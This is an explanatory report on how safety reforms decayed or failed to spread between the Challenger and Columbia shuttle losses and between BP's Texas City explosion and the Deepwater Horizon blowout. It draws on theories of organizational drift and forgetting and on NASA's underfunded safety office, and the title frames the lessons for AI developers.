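# How safety reforms faded between Challenger and Columbia and between Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and what this suggests for AI developers

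## Four accidents and the reforms made between them

A safety reform is a change in rules, organization, staffing or equipment that an organization makes after an accident and intends to last. Some reforms fade over the years, and others survive only in the part of the organization where people died. Two pairs of accidents in the United States show both outcomes in unusual detail. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, rebuilt its safety system, and lost Columbia with seven more people in February 2003. An explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. BP then began a large refinery safety program, and in April 2010 one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon.

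Official investigators examined all four accidents in detail, so a reader can follow a single reform from its recommendation to just before the next disaster. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face the similar problem of keeping their safety commitments for years under commercial pressure.

### From Challenger to Columbia

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Their manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, shipped each motor in four segments, and workers at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked them. At each joint, a lip on one segment slid into a slot on the next, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter inch thick, had to keep the burning gas inside.

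The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that this seal worked only if the O-ring responded quickly at ignition. Gas pressure was supposed to push the O-ring into the gap between the metal parts, but the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap by up to 0.029 inches in the first 0.6 seconds. The rubber had to spring back into shape fast enough to follow the metal. Cold rubber does this more slowly, and a squeezed O-ring at 75°F recovered five times as readily as one at 30°F.

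On the morning of January 28, 1986, the air at the pad was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The Commission estimated that the coldest point of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Smoke puffed from that joint less than a second after ignition. Hot gas later breached the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had tried to stop it in a teleconference with NASA managers at Kennedy and at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described the soot he had found between the O-rings after a cold launch in January 1985. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

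NASA officials objected. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty, and its managers reversed the recommendation. Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission that a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favor of launching.

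Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had flipped without his noticing: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." They couldn't prove it, and Boisjoly had said on the call that he had no data to quantify his concern. The Commission later found that every launch below 61°F had damaged at least one O-ring, compared with four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, which supports his concern. The senior officials who approved the launch heard nothing of the debate on the call because the Marshall manager in charge of shuttle projects decided not to report it to them.

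In June 1986 the Rogers Commission issued nine groups of recommendations. In the first, the Commission told NASA to change the joint, without ruling out any design early because of cost or schedule, and to have the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, oversee the work. It also wanted one program manager to control all shuttle money and work, because project managers had felt more accountable to their own field centers than to the program. It wanted more astronauts in management, a shuttle safety panel, and an end to the tendency of managers at Marshall to keep problems within the center. It asked NASA to review again every part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and to create a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency and enough staff to use it. The remaining groups covered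 landing safety, crew escape, maintenance, and a flight rate that NASA's resources could support.

After Challenger, NASA took 32 months to fly the shuttle again. According to NASA's 1987 progress report, *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the new booster joint had a metal latch that limited how far the parts could move, a third O-ring, a sealed insulation flap in place of the old putty, and heaters to keep the seals at 75°F or above. The engineers planned six full-scale test firings.

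The organizational changes were just as broad. NASA's *Actions to Implement the Recommendations* (1986) records that the agency cancelled all existing waivers for the most critical parts and made project teams justify each one again. A waiver is permission to fly with a part that does not meet a requirement. NASA also moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington and gave the program's new director control over its funding at the centers. It created the safety office too, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) later noted that the field centers kept their own safety staffs, which answered to the center directors. Outside NASA, President Reagan took private satellites off the shuttle's schedule, which removed one source of pressure to fly often.

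Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked the work while it was going on. GAO's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) divided the nine groups into 39 specific recommendations and found that NASA was acting on the intent of all of them. NASA departed from the Commission's wording on six. Some of these departures were arguably improvements. For instance, the safety panel reported to the new head of safety instead of to the shuttle's program manager. In two others, NASA kept an old practice under closer supervision. It could still waive periodic structural inspections of the orbiters if a new system tracked the waivers, and it could still take parts from one orbiter to supply another if a board chaired by headquarters approved. National Research Council reviewers also complained that a reluctance to stray far from earlier designs had constrained the new joint.

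On paper, then, NASA did nearly everything the Commission asked, and a general refusal to act cannot explain what happened next.

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before without the loss of a crew, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this piece had breached the wing's heat-shielding panels, and it identified the breach as the physical cause of the accident. During re-entry on February 1, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure from inside. The wing failed, and the shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing.

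The Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. It concluded that three practices from the Challenger period had returned by the time of the accident: too little concern when hardware behaved unexpectedly, a "silent" safety program, and schedule pressure, though it said that the agency of 2003 was not simply the agency of 1986 again. NASA had flown 87 shuttle missions between the return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia.

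### From Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

Oil and chemical companies distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety, also called occupational safety, means preventing injuries to individuals, such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, with measures like gloves and handrails. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large releases from industrial processes, which depends on things like tested alarms, sound pipes and relief valves of the right size. A site can be good at one and bad at the other. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that managers at Texas City had tried to improve safety from 2002 to 2005 but had worked mostly on personal safety, while process safety got worse.

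The explosion happened on March 23, 2005, as operators restarted a unit that raised the octane of gasoline. They were filling a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid, and the valve that should have drained it stayed closed for more than three hours. The normal level was six and a half feet, but by 1 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while a miscalibrated instrument showed less than nine feet and falling. The instrument's setting came from data sheets that probably nobody had updated since 1975. An early alarm had sounded, but a second high-level alarm failed.

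The overflow went to a blowdown drum, an old type of disposal vessel with a stack open to the air. A modern plant would have sent the liquid and vapor to a flare system, which burns off the gas at a safe distance. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. All of those killed were in or near temporary work trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

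The operators departed from the startup procedure, but investigators found that almost every startup of the unit since 2000 had involved high levels and similar departures. They also found that by March 23 the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. After BP merged with the refinery's owner, Amoco, in 1999, its chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending across the refineries. Texas City went from two control-board operators in that area to one, and in 2003 managers gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. Cost had also discouraged the refinery from replacing the drum with a flare. In 2004, after several internal studies had warned of serious hazards at the site, BP executives challenged the refineries to cut another 25 percent from their budgets for 2005.

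The U.S. Chemical Safety Board addressed its demands to several parties:

- BP was to add a director with process safety expertise to its board, improve incident reporting and adopt new measures of safety performance.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, was to hire specialized inspectors, examine the most dangerous plants thoroughly, and require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, reorganizations and budget cuts before making them.
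- The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, was to write guidance that kept trailers away from hazardous units. With the steelworkers' union it was also to develop standards on fatigue and on process safety indicators.
- Industry and OSHA were to get rid of blowdown drums like the one at Texas City.

BP pledged to eliminate such drums from its own sites and wrote a new policy on where trailers could stand.

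Months after the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board had also urged BP to convene outside experts to examine safety culture at its five U.S. refineries. BP did so, and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the panel. Three of the eleven members of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, had advised or testified in inquiries into the loss of Columbia. The panel warned that years without an accident can breed complacency and that "people can forget to be afraid."

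The panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries and made ten recommendations to BP in January 2007. In brief:

1. Directors and top executives should lead on process safety and set goals for it.
2. BP should build one comprehensive system for finding and reducing process safety risks at its U.S. refineries.
3. Everyone from executives to contractors should have the process safety knowledge their job requires.
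4. Each refinery should develop an open and trusting process safety culture.
5. Managers and supervisors should have clear process safety duties and answer for them.
6. Refinery managers should get better coordinated expert support.
7. BP should track process safety with indicators that warn of trouble as well as indicators that count failures.
8. BP should audit process safety effectively.
9. The board of directors should monitor progress and, for at least five years, employ an independent monitor who reports to it.
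10. BP should use the lessons of Texas City to become an industry leader in process safety.

The panel's recommendations were demanding. The ninth called for a monitor to oversee the program for a fixed term, which the Rogers Commission had not requested in that form. But the panel was assigned five refineries, and its recommendations applied only to refineries. To address safety across the company, BP created the Operating Management System, a single set of requirements for leadership, risk, procedures and equipment that was meant to govern every BP operation, from refineries to oil fields. BP began introducing it site by site in 2008 but was late to bring it to drilling.

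BP's Macondo well lay under about a mile of water in the Gulf of Mexico. BP designed the well and hired Transocean to supply the rig and its crew and Halliburton to do the cementing. A drilling crew holds back oil and gas with the weight of a fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, traced the trouble to April 9, 2010, when mud began leaking into cracks more than 18,000 feet below sea level. The crew plugged the leak, and BP stopped the well short of its planned depth. The crew then had to seal the well so that a cheaper rig could come later to produce the oil.

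Sealing the well meant pumping cement down a steel pipe and up around its outside. BP's engineers were so worried about cracking the rock again that they gave up several safety margins. The crew cleaned the hole by circulating about 350 barrels of mud instead of the 2,760 needed for a full circulation. They pumped the cement slowly, and used so little that it would rise only half as far above the oil and gas as BP's own guidelines specified. They lightened it with nitrogen bubbles, although Halliburton's laboratory had found such a mixture unstable in February and again in April. BP received one of the bad results in an attachment, but apparently nobody there examined it. BP also used only six of the devices that keep the pipe centered in the hole, although a Halliburton engineer's simulations had shown that more were needed.

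Most of these choices had a reason, which is partly why nobody stopped. When the pumping ended with no mud lost, BP's team called the job a success and sent home the technicians who had been waiting to test the cement. The National Commission found no evidence that BP had formally assessed the risks of its repeated late changes to the closing procedure.

The cement did not hold. On the evening of April 20 the crew lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement was keeping oil and gas out. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that oil and gas were getting in, but the crew and BP's representatives accepted a harmless explanation and judged the test a success. They continued replacing heavy mud with seawater. Oil and gas came up the well, reached the rig shortly before 10 p.m. and exploded. The blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the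 seabed and the last defense, failed to seal the well. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

### Decay and failure to spread

| Reform | Date | Intended effect | State on the eve of the next accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA: new booster joint | 1986–88 | Seal reliably in cold and under load | In use; no part in the loss of Columbia |
| NASA: headquarters safety office | 1986 | Independent check on flight safety | Still there, but the safety program was "silent" again |
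| NASA: shuttle program run from headquarters | 1986–87 | Stop field centers from holding back problems | Reversed in 1996, when control returned to Johnson |
| NASA: flight rate matched to resources | 1986 | Relieve schedule pressure | Pressure had returned, now tied to building the space station |
| BP: new rules on trailers and blowdown drums | From 2005 | Keep people away from vapor releases, and prevent them | Aimed at refinery hazards; no bearing on a drilling rig |
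| BP: Baker Panel program | From 2007 | Rebuild process safety at five U.S. refineries | Still under way there; drilling outside its scope |
| BP: Operating Management System | From 2008 | One standard for all BP operations | Only beginning to take hold in Gulf drilling |

The NASA rows mostly describe decay, in which a reform is weakened or reversed after an organization has put it in place. The BP rows mostly describe failure to spread, in which an organization carries out a reform at the site of the accident but not in other operations with comparable hazards.

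Neither case is purely one of reforms fading. NASA's best reform, the new joint, lasted, but NASA never applied the same rigor to the foam on the tank next to it. Its safety office lacked part of its intended authority from the start, so decay cannot explain all of the office's weakness in 2003. BP had failed to spread a lesson once before. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP officials wrote that the site had unofficially sacrificed safety to cost reductions, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City never effectively adopted the lessons from Grangemouth.

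Decay and failure to spread need different remedies. Preventing decay requires pressure that continues after the memory of the accident has faded. For a lesson to spread, someone needs the duty and the power to apply it to operations that have not yet had an accident. An inspector who toured BP's U.S. refineries in early 2010 would have found the Baker Panel's reforms in progress and learned almost nothing about the danger at Macondo.

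## Theories and statistical evidence on why safety effort fades

Safety effort can fade without anyone deciding to weaken it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave one of the best-known explanations of how this happens. He first designed control systems for hazardous plants, but accident records prompted him to study the operators, then their managers, and eventually regulators and lawmakers.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

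Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organization's daily work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. Work that crosses the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organization can afford. Work that crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload is more than people can or will keep up with. Work that crosses the boundary of safe performance may lead to an accident.

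Between these boundaries people have a lot of freedom, because no rulebook covers every detail of a job. They try small variations, so a crew might do two tasks at once or skip a check on a busy shift. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas.

Random variation in how people work has no overall direction by itself, but two steady pressures push it toward the boundary of safe performance. Managers want lower costs, and nearly everyone tends toward less effort. People therefore keep the variations that save money or work and drop the ones that don't. The result is drift, a gradual movement toward unsafe operation through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

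People often can't see the drift because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. A worker who bypasses one layer usually sees nothing happen, and the danger depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers. For this reason, Rasmussen expected layered defenses to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

His main example was the ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people made the decisions about the ship's stability, the loading of trucks and passengers, the berths, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see the combined effect. BP's cementing decisions at Macondo look similar.

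Rasmussen argued that if someone had prevented the final mistake before an accident, a different one would probably have set it off later. If he is right, fixing whatever failed last does little good. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly warned that narrow technical fixes create a false belief that the underlying problem is gone.

Rasmussen also doubted two common remedies. An organization can widen the margin between normal work and the danger point, but people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. A reform therefore needs counter-pressure, meaning any lasting force against savings in cost, time or effort that reduce safety. Rasmussen preferred to make the danger point visible and let people practice working near it, which he thought could be safer than relying on a large hidden margin that erodes unnoticed.

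Rasmussen's model gives a good reason to expect a one-time reform to decay, but no estimate of how long that takes. It is a diagram without units, and he did not measure how fast organizations drift. Much of his evidence came from reconstructions of disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and accident records leave out the organizations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe.

### Why quiet years mislead

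The pressure to cut safety spending can also grow because the spending works. After the loss of Columbia, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described this process as feedback loops in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005). In their account, each success in meeting the launch schedule raised expectations and increased the pressure to launch. Fixing problems made people complacent. Complacency and budget cuts then reduced the safety effort, which raised the risk. But accidents usually take years to happen, so the cuts seemed harmless and managers could justify more.

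A simple simulation of these loops produced cycles in which risk rose unnoticed as safety effort fell. The researchers drew the counterintuitive lesson that a program needs its closest safety review when it looks most successful.

The cycle depends on people reading a quiet period as proof of safety, but the shuttle's 87 safe missions between the two accidents were weak evidence. If every flight independently had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be (1 − *p*)^87. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest loss rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, which is 0.034, or about 1 in 30.

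| True chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 87 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 3% |
| 1 in 30 | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |

A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of losing its crew on each flight would still have completed this many flights without a loss about 42 percent of the time. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out that rate with the same confidence, which would have taken roughly 50 years at its pace from 1988 to 2003.

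The shuttle had probably still become safer after Challenger, and the 87 flights are some evidence of this. NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th flight, and a vehicle with a loss rate of 1 in 25 would have had only a 3 percent chance of completing 87 flights without a loss. But this calculation assumes a constant risk. If the risk was rising, the early flights were even weaker evidence about the safety of the later ones.

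A count of losses also leaves out near misses. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, call a faulty process that happens to end well a "spurious success" and argue that such cases make it harder to learn. NASA had one in 2002, when insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and there was little follow-up, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The next year, the same kind of debris destroyed Columbia.

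### Simulating an independent safety authority

After Columbia, NASA set up an independent technical authority, a group of senior engineers who made safety-related technical decisions and whose budget and chain of command were separate from the programs they judged. NASA asked the MIT group to help find ways to tell whether the authority was working well.

Dulac and colleagues built a simulation from nine connected parts:

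- the level of risk, which depended on things like inspections and the vehicle's age
- the money and priority given to safety
- the number, skill and experience of safety staff
- the aging and maintenance of the shuttles
- the launch rate and schedule pressure
- the quality of safety work
- the reporting and investigation of incidents
- management's sense of success
- the authority itself, including its workload, prestige and power

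They ran the simulation 200 times, with each run covering about 1,000 simulated months. In each run, they randomly varied the settings that described the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

The authority lasted in more than 75 percent of the runs. Its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly at first, then declined as people began to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. But the decline leveled off, and risk stayed low for decades. In one typical run, the next serious incident or accident came around month 850, after about 70 years, when old hardware was causing problems that were hard to eliminate.

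In the remaining runs, the authority rose quickly and then collapsed because some combination of too little money, support or staff kept it from having a sustained effect. Past a tipping point, the losses reinforced each other. Accidents became frequent and brought money back into safety, but the authority had lost too much credibility to make use of it. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because it suggests that another disaster may not repair a safety program.

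A heavy workload could start the collapse. Investigators kept up with a small increase in incidents, but when the increase was large they cut corners, their fixes got worse, and more incidents followed. The researchers also found a weakness in the authority's design. Its senior engineers had protected budgets, but the "trusted agents" who helped them also worked for the projects under review, and employees outside the authority did much of the safety analysis.

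In the simulation, the backlog of open investigations was a more useful warning sign than the number of waivers, which climbed only after risk was already rising fast. Another promising sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. In an earlier version of the simulation, giving contractors more work barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee them, and then risk jumped.

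The 75 percent figure depends on the starting values and the 30 percent range that the researchers chose, so it is not the probability that NASA's authority would survive. They built the simulation from accident reports, interviews and Nancy Leveson's long association with NASA. They checked that each part behaved sensibly on its own, but they had not yet tested the warning signs at NASA itself. The simulation is better evidence of how an authority could fail than of how often that would happen.

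### What the statistics show

Researchers have also looked for forgetting across whole industries, and the clearest result comes from coal mining. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU), examined fatal accidents at U.S. coal mines from 1983 to 2006, using data on 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents. BYU News summarized his estimates in *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85 percent for two years. Then the effect faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the risk of a fatal one by only 7 percent, and only for a year.

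Madsen could not tell from his data why mines forget. He suspected staff turnover, which ran at 37 percent a year in the industry. If the people who left were a random selection, only about a tenth of those who worked at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later. This fits the timing he found, but it is weak evidence that turnover is the cause. Turnover also can't be the only cause, because employees who stay forget too. *How to Communicate Accidents*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that Barry Throness tested employees at his own company on past incidents and concluded that corporate memory of accidents lasts about three years.

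Organizations that launched rockets forgot more slowly. Madsen and Vinit Desai, in *Failing to Learn* (2010), studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and included a term for how fast past experience loses its value. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that after one year the organizations in the study kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

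If knowledge kept shrinking by 11 percent every year, half of it would be gone after six years and about 86 percent after 17, the gap between Challenger and Columbia. This is an extrapolation, and the shuttle was unusual because it rarely failed. About 9 percent of the launches in the data failed, so most organizations had failures to remind them of the risks far more often than the shuttle program did.

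Liu and Triantis simulated this problem in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In their model, an organization's knowledge grows when its attention to safety is high and declines when attention drops. Simulated firms that emphasized safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, so it only shows what earlier findings would imply.

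*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, develops a theory from the two shuttle losses and tests it on drug companies, measuring attention to safety rather than accidents. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a sample of 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as a drug withdrawn for safety reasons or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, companies filed significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials, but this caution faded over time.

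The researchers concluded that companies alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals because they can't give both their full attention. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample contradicted this. But patents and trials are rough measures of attention, and the theory came from two accidents at a single agency, which the researchers already knew had ended badly.

*Driven to Distraction* (Park, Lehman and Ramanujam, 2023) examined accident reports from U.S. natural gas pipeline operators from 2002 to 2012. After failures that operators blamed on human error, they had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The paper attributes this to human error drawing attention away from other hazards. If so, a safety program can maintain its overall effort and still neglect a growing hazard.

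The studies disagree about how well organizations learn from each other's accidents. Madsen found that a fatal accident at one mine lowered the risk at other U.S. mines by only 2.5 to 3 percent, compared with 85 percent at the mine itself. The effect grew stronger after three or four years, probably because of tighter regulation, and then tapered off. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, found that U.S. freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 learned more from others' accidents than from their own. These lessons reached the railroads through regulation and the recommendations of outside investigators. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, since in both industries outside bodies seem to have done much to spread lessons between companies.

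Safety improvements do not always fade. Dahlin and colleagues note that the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half over 25 years and the risk of train accidents by 70 percent, while hospitals made little or no progress in reducing deaths from errors. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the rate of incidents at nuclear plants fell by roughly 70 percent after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, most likely because of new safety measures around the world. The distribution of severity did not change, so an incident that did occur was about as likely as before to become very large. These declines in risk would be hard to explain if every reform lapsed within five years.

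### Normal accidents and high reliability

An older dispute is whether good organization can prevent disasters at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his terms, a system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, and that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

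In his view, adding backups can make matters worse because each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

High reliability theory began with organizations that do dangerous work and rarely have disasters, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid operators. Its proponents credit four habits: leaders agree that safety and performance are both top priorities, a shared culture lets people on the spot make decisions within central rules, the organization studies its accidents and near misses, and it uses plenty of backups. The theories directly contradict each other on backups.

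Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticize both theories. They point out that backups, which Perrow focuses on, are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between parts. They also argue that the organizations high reliability researchers hold up as models had an easier problem. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep planes far apart, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. The shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers at any time and just over 4,000 parts in the most critical categories, and its engineers never fully understood why foam came off the tank.

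As a compromise, Cooke (2003) proposed in *Learning from Incidents* that small incidents will always happen in a complex system, but an organization that encourages people to report them can learn enough to make serious ones rarer.

Perrow's theory is a useful warning against blaming every accident on fading safety effort, since a disaster could happen with every reform intact. But it fits the shuttle losses poorly, because engineers had seen damaged O-rings and falling foam on earlier flights and NASA had come to accept them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. High reliability theory describes good habits, but it is harder to keep them when budgets shrink. Rasmussen's model is more helpful for that problem because it assumes permanent pressure against those habits.

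### From industries to a single organization

None of this work can predict whether or when a particular organization will have its next accident. Perrow's theory classifies systems by type and doesn't predict when accidents will happen. High reliability researchers choose their model organizations by their long safe records, but the shuttle also flew 87 successful missions between Challenger and Columbia.

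The statistical studies report averages for how long safety lessons last, and those averages differ. If the lessons of Challenger had faded as quickly as those in the coal mines, they would have been gone by about 1991, but NASA flew safely for more than a decade after that. At the slower rate found for rocket launchers, some of the lessons would have remained in 2003, but NASA still lost Columbia that year.

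Even a large effect on safety can be impossible to detect at a single mine. Madsen estimated that a typical coal mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, which is about a 2 percent chance over five years. A reform that cut the risk by 85 percent throughout those five years would lower the chance to 0.3 percent. Either way, the manager will almost certainly see five years without a death, and can't tell from the accident record whether the reform is still working. The manager would have to check other things, such as the backlog of investigations, the money and staff that safety work still gets, and whether good engineers still want to do it.

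## Safety offices without their own money or authority

A reform can be too weak to work from the start. The headquarters safety office NASA created after Challenger never had the "direct authority" the Rogers Commission had requested, and it paid only a small part of the field centers' safety staff costs.

### The silent safety program

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

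NASA's safety staff was small and lacked independence. The Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had 20 people at headquarters. Only two of them worked on shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At Kennedy, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for flight.

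These offices missed a pattern that a simple count would have revealed. Engineers found O-ring damage or leakage in the joints between booster segments on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the missions from the tenth flight to Challenger's last. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, told the Commission that NASA had the data and that, properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you." Nobody had assembled it, and the Commission concluded that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident.

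### The office of July 1986

NASA's Administrator, James Fletcher, abolished the post of Chief Engineer and gave its safety duties to a new associate administrator who reported directly to him. He appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to the new post.

NASA's safety organization improved in many ways after Challenger. NASA said in 1987 that every center had a new safety director who reported to the head of the center, and that Marshall and Kennedy had moved their reliability and quality staff out of the engineering organizations. NASA expected its own safety workforce to grow by about 24 percent in 1987 and 35 percent in 1988. It was also setting up a way for employees and contractors to report a hazard if their managers did not respond. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's group of safety advisers, noted that safety staff now had to sign off on design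 reviews, test results and launch criteria. It added that the safety office's success would depend largely on support from NASA management.

Rodney still could not tell the centers' safety staff what to do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the associate administrator was responsible for policy, advice, coordination and budgets, but not for carrying out safety work, which the Rogers Commission had intended the role to include. In 1987, GAO judged that NASA was acting on the intent of every Rogers Commission recommendation, but the Board concluded in 2003 that NASA had never met the intent of this one.

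### Who paid the safety staff

*Space Program Safety* (1990), a later report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NASA's new safety structure looked adequate but that its funding undermined it. NASA planned to spend over $500 million on safety, reliability and quality in fiscal year 1990. Most of this was for the main contractors, to make their own products safe. About $124 million was for the safety organizations at the field centers, which were supposed to check that work. More than 90 percent of those organizations' budgets came from the project offices they checked or from the headquarters offices that supervised the projects.

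The safety organization at Marshall had $13.4 million. The headquarters safety office contributed $1.1 million of that, for specified tasks only. The other 92 percent came from the offices that the safety organization reviewed and from their superiors, and Marshall's safety officials had to negotiate with the projects for part of it.

Most of the people who ran these safety offices disliked the funding arrangement. The safety director at Johnson wrote in 1989 that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity," and pointed out that NASA had used the same arrangement before Challenger. He said every center except Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland wanted central funding. Goddard's safety managers said they had had no funding problems.

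GAO found no case in which the funding had made safety work less effective, though it heard of one dispute. Officials at Johnson said that the space station project had given safety far too little money and then refused a request for more, so they ran what they called a "minimal" program with money from another source. GAO recommended that NASA put the whole safety oversight budget under the associate administrator. NASA declined, and the Board found that it still had not made the change by 2003.

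### The case against separate funding

NASA refused, arguing mainly that the people who run a project are responsible for its safety. If a separate office paid for safety, project managers might start leaving safety decisions to that office. The centers' safety staff would also be less involved in the projects and might lose touch with the work they were supposed to judge. NASA thought it was healthy for the safety staff to defend their budgets against competing needs, and it expected central funding to require many more administrators.

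GAO agreed that project managers should stay responsible for safety and control most of the money for it. But it argued that they should not control the budget for checking how well they carry out that responsibility. This oversight budget was about 1 percent of NASA's research and development spending. GAO wanted NASA's top officials to settle conflicts between the needs of a project and those of oversight.

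GAO has the better argument about money, because a safety engineer can attend the same meetings and inspect the same hardware whoever pays the salary. But the worry about losing touch was reasonable. The Board found that NASA's system safety engineers, who study how hazards arise across a whole vehicle, worked apart from mainstream engineering and were too weak to influence designs. It also found the opposite problem at Kennedy, where quality inspectors worked inside the organization that prepared the shuttle and risked becoming too familiar with it.

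### How the funding limits a safety engineer

To see the effect of this funding, suppose a shuttle safety engineer in the late 1990s wanted to know whether foam from the external tank could break the panels on the front edge of the wing.

1. The shuttle program has already decided how much safety work to "buy" from the center, as the Board put it, so the engineer's time is committed to other tasks.
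2. The engineer's manager agrees that the question matters but has no money to move. Johnson's officials told GAO that they could not spend one project's funds on another project's problem.
3. The engineer asks the shuttle program to pay for a test. Its managers regard foam damage as a maintenance problem, so they turn the request down in favor of something that seems more urgent.
4. The engineer raises the concern at a review anyway, but has no test results. The Board observed that the other side in such meetings almost always had more information and more ability to analyze it.
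5. Even an engineer who wins the argument can only advise, because the program controls the technical requirements and can waive them.
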